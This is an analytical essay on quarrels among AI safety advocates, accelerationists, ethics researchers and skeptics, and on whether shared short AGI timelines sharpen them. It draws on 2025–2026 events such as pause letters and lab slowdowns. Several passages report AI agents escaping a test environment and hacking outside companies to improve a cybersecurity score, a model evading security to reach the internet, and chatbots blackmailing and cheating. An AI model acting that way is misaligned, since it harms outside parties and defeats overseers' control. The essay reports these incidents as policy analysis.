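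In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their November 2025 reply to critics, the founders accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of reasoning more like theologians than scientists (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares had cited cases of chatbots blackmailing, cheating and praising Hitler as signs of alien drives. The founders answer that people do all of these things, so the cases fit human drives better. They also reject the comparison between evolution and AI training, because evolution shapes behavior only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They doubt that humanity gets only one try at making AI safe. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in the same position, while developers find and fix its faults.

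Only the last of these arguments has much to do with timing, and it is about how gradually AI becomes powerful, not when AGI arrives. Some of the founders' opponents welcomed the essay. In January 2026 a reader posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about AI risk, and it reached a score of 108.

The earlier illustration helps explain why people with such different timelines could still clash. In the version where delay immediately reduces the future's value by 3%, a safety advocate who puts p at 0.8 and r at 20% values delay at +0.05. An accelerationist who puts r at 1% values it at −0.026 if p is also 0.8, and at −0.0285 if p is 0.3. The gap is slightly larger when the accelerationist has the longer timeline. If one side thinks delay is harmful whether or not AGI is near, the other side's belief that it is near can be enough to raise the stakes.

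### Effective accelerationists rarely argue about dates

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who started the effective accelerationism movement under the name "Beff Jezos", is better known for his views on risk than for any forecast. In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres quotes him as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another leading accelerationist, says that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it".

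Verdon's and Andreessen's arguments don't depend on when AGI arrives. Verdon draws on physics to argue that life and intelligence arose because they are good at using up energy, that markets and companies are even better at it, and that people should help the process along by spreading across the galaxy. AGI would be a means to that end. Torres objects that Verdon derives what people should do from what the universe does. Andreessen argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI is code that people own and control, without the drive to survive that living things evolved. If he is right, AGI would be safe whenever it arrived.

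Leopold Aschenbrenner thought effective accelerationists didn't really believe in AGI, while Torres describes them as wanting to build it. The movement is loose enough to include both. Either way, there is little basis for assuming that its members expect AGI soon.

They are hostile to people who want to slow AI development, whom they call "doomers" and "decels". Verdon has written that "deceleration is the real killer". In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, also from 2023, Andreessen called preventing AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Making that accusation requires believing only that AI will soon be useful in medicine. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI companies, so he has a financial stake in how governments regulate them.

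Torres explains the hostility differently, as a "family dispute" between accelerationists and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future and often worry about AGI. Such disputes, Torres adds, can be vicious. Both groups want a huge civilization in space, and both are relaxed about machines replacing biological humans. On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put them about an inch apart, with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as biased algorithms, three feet away. Verdon himself has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things". But an inch seems too small for a disagreement about whether AGI might kill everyone, and Torres, who opposes both groups, has a reason to minimise the difference between them. If shared ideals do make the quarrel worse, it can be explained without assuming that both sides expect AGI soon.

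### Two White House advisers

In 2025 David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two venture capitalists who advised the White House on AI, were the most influential accelerationists to reject talk of imminent AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, to many people's disappointment, Sacks wrote on X that "doomer" predictions had been wrong, because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance and none was improving itself into superintelligence. He was mainly rejecting a fast takeoff, which a person can do while still expecting AGI fairly soon. Krishnan plainly rejected a short timeline, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved.

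A single disappointing product was weak evidence for either conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, expect AI to change society slowly. They called the shift in opinion after GPT-5 strange, even though it moved toward their own view, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one release changed their view of where AI was heading. By early 2026 the forecast dates on FutureSearch's chart were moving earlier again.

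Sacks's sharpest public dispute was with Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the light and finds that the shapes in the bedroom really are creatures. He complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was "just a tool". Sacks responded on X, accusing Anthropic of stirring up fear to gain control of regulation and blaming it for what he called a frenzy of state laws.

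Clark thought powerful AI was close and Sacks had dismissed the takeoff that Clark feared, so they disagreed about the future of AI as well as about policy. But Sacks's accusation was about who would write the rules and which companies would benefit, and a company and a government official can fight bitterly over legislation whatever they expect from AI. Sacks wanted to stop states from regulating AI separately, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws.

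### The pause letter and the quarrel over attention

Some critics oppose both accelerationists and safety advocates. Their dispute with safety advocates became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Gebru had lost her job at Google in a dispute over that paper, although Google said she had resigned. Within days, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated material, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. While the letter warned about nonhuman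 minds that might replace people, they wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing, including exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power. Bender later argued in *The AI Con*, written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, that people who predict doom from AI and people who promote it feed the same hype.

Many of the letter's supporters thought AI might soon rival people at most tasks, which the critics considered a fantasy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the complaints that followed from each side. Ethics researchers complained that safety advocates were a narrow, privileged group that was better at winning over students and officials, and was "hijacking" the conversation while present harms went unaddressed. Some said that companies had punished them for raising concerns about AI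 and were now investing in work on existential risk. Others traced AI safety back to eugenics. Safety researchers complained that their critics used insults instead of arguments and dismissed language models as "spicy autocorrect". They compared working only on present harms to rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were the same thing, but soon learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) quotes this remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and finds the hostility less mutual than it suggests. He had expected both sides to tell the other to be quiet, but found that nearly all such demands came from the ethics side. He also points out that Gebru and Torres shortened a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, who had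 called superintelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. They left out the rest of the sentence, where Hinton said that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

Häggström acknowledges that he is mostly on the safety side, which may affect what he notices. Bristow and his co-authors record insults from safety advocates too, such as calling ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues". A group that already has governments' attention also has less need to tell its rivals to be quiet.

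#### Does one side's gain hurt the other?

The ethics researchers' main complaint depends on there being a fixed amount of attention and money for AI's dangers, so that safety can gain only at the expense of ethics. Häggström points out that concern about one danger might instead make people take the whole subject more seriously. He cites two early studies. Grunewald used several measures of attention to AI ethics and found that interest and resources grew substantially in the rest of 2023 after the publicity about extinction that spring. Friedrich ran an experiment in which reading about AI safety made people more supportive of action on AI ethics. The evidence so far counts against the complaint, but it is limited. The first study can't separate the effect of the publicity from that of ChatGPT's popularity, and an experiment on readers is weak evidence of how foundations divide their grants.

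However, if ethics researchers thought they were losing funding and influence to people who believed in a fantasy, their anger would be understandable even if their field was growing.

If both sides expected AGI soon, this dispute would probably calm down, which is the opposite of the effect claimed for a shared deadline. Existential risk is easier to call a distraction if AGI is very far off or impossible. Häggström wants people to stop calling safety a "long-term" concern, since many experts now think the critical moment could come this decade. An ethics researcher who came to expect AGI in five years could still care most about discrimination, but would find it much harder to describe safety research as a waste of attention.

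Bristow and colleagues doubt that there are two camps. Some people work on both kinds of harm, and members of each supposed camp disagree among themselves about whether AI will soon do most useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, and how much control society has over technology. Both groups distrust the companies and support many of the same regulations. They differ mostly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is and in their values. Safety researchers tend to count the interests of everyone, including future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Bristow and colleagues warn that sorting everyone into two groups makes conflicts worse because people lose the "surprising validators" who can explain one group to the other.

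The alliances aren't stable either. Häggström has seen people group any two of ethics, safety and accelerationism against the third. He would group ethicists with safety advocates, because both want AI companies to be more careful, while Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists. In June 2023, at a public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, argued together against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. They were unlikely allies, because LeCun wanted fewer restrictions on AI.

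### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Bengio and Hinton for their work on neural networks. By 2023 Bengio and Hinton were warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was ridiculing the idea. That October he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to keep control of AI, and told Tegmark that he was giving them ammunition, as were Hinton and Bengio. When others suggested that technology companies had invented the extinction threat, Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about it. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were inadvertently helping companies that wanted to ban open research. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio backed a California bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models. LeCun opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed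 it.

In October 2024, LeCun estimated that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, though he thought it could easily take much longer. He remarked that this wasn't far from Altman's view, and it overlapped with the 5 to 20 years that Hinton had given, without much confidence, in 2023. LeCun is often portrayed in these arguments as thinking AGI is far away, and he does think language models can't get there.

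They clearly disagreed about whether people could control such a system and whether everyone should have it. LeCun expected engineers to design AI with safe objectives, and thought the real danger was a few companies owning it. His position suited his employer, Meta, which gave away its models at the time. That may have influenced him, but Bengio, who worked at a university, had no comparable commercial reason to take the other side. The three men had agreed about neural networks for decades, when most of their field disagreed with them, and that may have made the break more painful, much as Elmore's word for Besiroglu suggests.

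### A polite disagreement about nearly everything

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Daniel Kokotajlo's group far more than LeCun does with Hinton. The two groups published their main work in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's group, described superintelligence within three years, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compared AI to electricity and predicted decades of gradual change.

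Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI helps or harms people when somebody uses it, not when a laboratory develops it. Companies first have to turn a model into a useful product. People must then learn to use it, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each step can be slow. Air traffic control, for example, still uses old technology. A more capable model can't remove most of these obstacles, so they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly.

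Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that hospitals and courts still mostly use old statistical methods, and that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that this gave too much weight to the most cautious users. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals, and argued that only a few early adopters matter for their scenario, above all the AI laboratories.

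The two groups also disagreed about how fast AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor cited self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop and which companies could test only as quickly as safety allowed. Their critics replied that teenagers learn to drive in months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from experience. These critics expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. They accept that this will happen gradually, but compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but dangerously steep to ski down.

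#### The joint essay

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen attended a two-day workshop at which participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, drafted a statement, and the two groups revised it until both accepted it. Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published the result in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It sets out eleven points of agreement, some of which still contain large differences.

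| Subject | What both groups accepted | What still divided them |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It will spread gradually and work mostly as a tool | Whether that period is likely to end within ten years |
| Strong AGI, if it arrives within a decade | Life would not be normal | Whether a laboratory could build it without long experience in the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about doing real jobs |
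| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years |
| Size of the effects | At least as large as the internet's | Whether AI will then become more important than any earlier technology |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on AI much smarter than people |
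| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an intelligence explosion |

The other four points are about policy. Both groups want to keep today's AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want developers to submit to independent audits and report on safety, and they want governments to hire people who understand AI. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

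The groups defined strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035, all later than their medians when they published *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The five agreed that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. They also agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently by then, a forecast that already looks too cautious.

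#### Why a middle position is hard to find

Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why they distrusted attempts to find a compromise between the two sides. They think each side has its own account of how technology affects society, its own vocabulary, and its own idea of what counts as evidence, so someone who borrows from both may end up with contradictory beliefs. They accept that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything.

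The difference also makes conversation difficult. When the other side asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor say it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to answer because they think nobody can usefully describe a world that depends so much on political choices. The other side sees this refusal as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Scott Alexander, who helped write the reply to them, treats self-improving AI as the central question, although they think the same outside obstacles would limit its effects. He also answered their doubts about superhuman forecasting by discussing how evolution shaped the brain, when their point was that people's abilities depend on their tools, including AI.

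They also reject the idea that they are at the sceptical end of a scale. They expect AI to be as important as electricity, and suggest that their own position may be the moderate one some readers are looking for.

The joint essay doesn't contradict this. The two sides' agreement is mostly about the next few years, policy, and what would follow if strong AGI came soon. They haven't settled on a compromise between their two pictures of 2040, and their expectations haven't clearly converged since. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland made a similar change. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written in AI as Normal Technology that there is "mounting evidence" of AI agents working alone for very long periods on certain tasks, but their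 argument never depended on AI being unable to do this.

### Bitterness and competition

On its own, this polite exchange fits the claim that a shared deadline makes disputes fiercer, because the two groups had no shared deadline and stayed calm. The quarrel over the pause letter doesn't fit, because its two sides were at least as far apart about AGI and accused each other of bigotry, hype and bad faith. Elmore and the founders of Mechanize also clashed without sharing a date, and so, as far as their statements show, did Clark and Sacks. Disputes can therefore be bitter without a shared short timeline, though these cases don't rule out that one makes them worse.

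Competition for attention, money and influence over policy fits the bitter disputes better. Ethics researchers thought safety advocates were taking their funding and audience, Sacks and Anthropic wanted different laws, and LeCun feared that Hinton's warnings would help his own employer's competitors. But Narayanan and Kapoor were competing too. They wrote that belief in superintelligence "currently dominates the discourse" and offered governments a different approach. They still thanked Alexander for a good-faith reply and kept working with his colleagues.

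Several things may have kept them polite. Over the previous year they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people who disagreed with them, and found it much easier to understand an opponent that way than through published rebuttals. They and Kokotajlo's group wanted many of the same policies, so neither had to defeat the other to get them. Nobody had lost a job or felt betrayed, and neither side claimed that the other's beliefs were a cover for profit or prejudice. People made such accusations repeatedly in the bitter disputes. The accusations may have been a result of the anger as much as a cause, but whether people made them is a better guide to how they treated each other than when they expected AGI.

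## Whether disputes grew fiercer as forecasts shortened in 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in the first months of 2026, so comparing the two years gives a rough test of whether expecting AGI soon makes people fight harder. If it does, 2026 should have more protest resignations, lawsuits, political spending and public insults than 2025.

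### Signs of hostility in the two years

Nobody appears to have counted these disputes systematically, so the comparison depends on the best-known cases. The most alarming came in 2026. That April, police arrested a man for allegedly throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) also mentions a legislator in Indianapolis who said someone had shot at his home and left a note reading "no more data centers". The attack on Altman's home started a fierce debate about AI safety rhetoric, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. But two incidents are too few to show a trend, and people can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity bills without any view on AGI.

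Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic had largely avoided protest resignations until Jacob Coxon left in September. Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

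Two of Coxon's colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. All three seem to have shared much the same fears, but only Coxon thought they were a reason to leave. He urged other researchers to consider "what the next few years will actually feel like", so a short timeline probably made his decision more urgent.

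The best-known protest resignations before his were at OpenAI in the spring of 2024, when forecasts were also getting shorter. Resignations fit the claim better than any other sign of hostility, although there are only a handful of them.

Political spending matches the change in forecasts less closely. Leading the Future, a political fund for candidates who favour light regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. GPT-5's disappointing release came the same month, when talk of imminent AGI was going out of fashion. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards, and Transformer reported another wave of donations to AI-related funds in April. The amounts increased as forecasts shortened, but political donors usually give more as an election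 approaches, and the United States held midterm elections in November 2026.

Lawsuits add little to the comparison. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, but he first sued in 2024.

Public insults were common in both 2025 and 2026, and it is hard to say which year's were harsher. In August 2025, David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Fortune (2025), and two months later he accused Anthropic of stirring up fear. In 2026, Amodei called OpenAI "mendacious", and Mark Zuckerberg said that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

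### A summer of incidents and pauses

The main argument of 2026 was whether to slow development of the most capable models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives a timeline. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4, the company became the first leading laboratory to call for a way to pause AI development worldwide. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

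On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might cross the most serious threshold for cyberattacks in its safety policy.

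The two companies briefly had a new disagreement, over the pauses. In mid-August Anthropic said its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

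The pauses were limited. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, ten days after announcing its pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It stopped training its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model got around the company's security and reached the internet. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay a precaution, not a response to any incident.

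### Who wanted to slow down

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

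By one rough count that evening, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei signed, and according to SmarterX, so did Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said in July that OpenAI's researchers had helped shape it.

Several signatories gave short timelines as their reason for signing. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. His colleague Leo Gao compared one to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses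 that the signatories disagree with one another.

On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported on the essay and the support it received. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with almost the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected other leaders' reactions. The table adds what they have said elsewhere about timing.

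| Leader | Coordinated slowdown | Timing, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | For, but against a pause | AI may be able to build its successors without people "in the near future" |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | For, with progress still rapid | His company aims for AI to do a significant part of its research by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | For, once people settle the details | AGI within two to three years |
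| Elon Musk (xAI) | For | Said at Davos in January that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or by 2027 at the latest |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | For careful pacing, but against control by a few companies | None |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Against | None, though he promotes "personal superintelligence" |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Against | Spoke in September of AGI arriving |
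| Donald Trump | Against | None |

Huang is the most useful case here because a belief that AGI is far off cannot explain his opposition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he and OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI the same week others were pleading for a slowdown. He still said "we don't need any new laws", arguing that companies that release bad products lose customers. Zuckerberg made a similar argument about legal liability.

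They also saw the danger differently. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), an overview of the essays that technology leaders published in July, Huang and Zuckerberg fear that a few companies or governments will control powerful AI, while Amodei and the letter's supporters fear that it will spread faster than anyone can contain it. Both fears become more pressing if AGI is near. Money may matter too, since a slowdown could leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

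Trump was harsher. Two days after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called people who wanted a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). At the start of October he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*), although the White House had just agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. His argument was about beating China, and he could make it equally well about any important technology.

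### Rivals on the same side

In several ways, the people in this dispute found it easier to agree in 2026 than before, although their shared belief that AGI was near had been expected to divide them. In February, Amodei and Altman declined to join hands for a photograph. On November 30, both published essays in favour of limiting the pace of AI, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed people's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them. Musk, who had spent years suing OpenAI, reposted Amodei's essay with the comment "Dario is right".

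At the end of September, the heads of six competing technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is weak evidence of agreement about slowing down, because it is voluntary and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

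Employees sometimes cooperated while their employers competed for business. Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War over the military use of its AI, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms it had refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff at both companies publicly backed limits on military AI and accused officials of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in.

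Some of the agreement depended on careful wording. In October 2025 no head of a leading US laboratory would sign a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The 2026 letter was far easier to sign because it asked only for the option of slowing down. Nate Soares called it a good step but said it was "softpedaling", and wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop. Mowshowitz mostly agreed, but thought many signers would have refused if the letter had used the word "stop".

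The main objection to slowing down concerned China. One economist asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that many leading figures want to believe both that the world must slow AI down together and that America must win a race. Amodei's plan contains both ideas.

### Who changed their mind

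Writers on AI policy often divide the field into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics, a division that Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* credits to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. By the autumn of 2026 it was hard to sort people into these groups. Axios had described Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, yet he was now writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter the same day Zuckerberg attacked the other laboratories. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side on an AI bill.

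Altman changed his position more clearly than anyone else, and he attributed the change to the Hugging Face incident. Nothing he said suggests that he had moved his date for AGI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China, gave no date for AGI when he called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in September and said AI needed guardrails (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

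Sacks's stance did not change. In January 2026 he warned that America could lose the AI race because of pessimism (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In June, after leaving the White House, he argued with other Trump allies over whether the government should restrict access to the strongest models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the pro-AI movement as splintering over the question. This public fight was among accelerationists and concerned China and national security.

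Mowshowitz writes that before the Hugging Face incident he would have opposed making AI companies slow down, because the available methods were poor and it was too early. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its models. He also quotes someone called Nick, who used to think a delay was pointless because an extra year at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. Nick now thinks six more months might decide how things turn out, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. Nick's is the only one of these changes that depends on how fast AI is improving, and it concerns what a delay would achieve.

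Daniel Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with short timelines, became more hopeful. After the July letter, he revised his published guesses about the future to give more weight to outcomes in which people choose wisely.

### How much slower

After Amodei and his critics agreed that AI should slow down, they still had to argue about how much. By November there was new evidence that they had little time. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research explained most of the change. Five days later Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which SmarterX describes as a doubling of the rate of progress.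 The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers could make the risks very small.

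Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), which gives his group's estimates of how much time each waiting period would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

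These are medians of very uncertain estimates, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The delay is longer for the later milestone, presumably because each generation of AI helps build the next, so lost time accumulates. By contrast, the group estimated that postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue.

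Lifland's group thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China would allow. So it wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for a deal with China. If China refused, the group thought America should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

They also disagreed about what to limit. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers to block models that become more capable without becoming safer. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, made points that support each side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, which suggests that measuring the computing power behind each model would miss much of that growth. But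 he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This was a serious but polite disagreement between people who expected AI to take over its own development soon. Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts and called the experiment useful practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found Amodei's confident opening frustrating and Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". But he strongly agreed with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to regulate frontier AI and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

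### Other things that happened in 2026

Rogue AI agents are the most obvious alternative explanation for the year's changes. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes a source who said the Hugging Face incident started a broader change of thinking inside the laboratories. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during cyber testing. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

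But the incidents can't explain everything, because Anthropic called for a pause mechanism nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the hack. Anthropic's reason was that AI might soon build its own successors, which is a claim about timing.

The incidents could also have changed two beliefs at once, because an agent that can break out of a test environment makes AGI look closer and AI look more dangerous. The earlier illustration shows how this could bring the two sides together. With p at 0.8, the accelerationist put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and opposed a delay, while the safety advocate put it at 20% and wanted one. If the incidents persuade the accelerationist to raise that estimate to 8%, and the safety advocate stays at 20%, the accelerationist's value for delay becomes +0.008. Both then favour delay, and the gap between their values falls from 0.076 to 0.048. These numbers are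 also invented, but Altman's change of position looks something like this.

Plans to go public could have made the companies more combative or more cautious. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June, reportedly at a value that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion. A company about to sell shares has a motive to attack its competitors and keep releasing models, but also to look responsible, and securities law requires it to tell investors about serious risks. An industry-wide slowdown would preserve the leading companies' advantage, which may be why Nadella insisted that a handful of them should not control it.

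The midterm elections and the prospect of new laws gave everyone a reason to speak up in the autumn, whatever they expected from AI. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports experts' fears that time to regulate before the midterms was running out fast. Strong Chinese models appeared around the same time. In July, one of them, Kimi K3, reached the level of the leading American models, and its makers let anyone download it. That helped both those who said a slowdown would hand the lead to China and those who said dangerous capabilities were already spreading.

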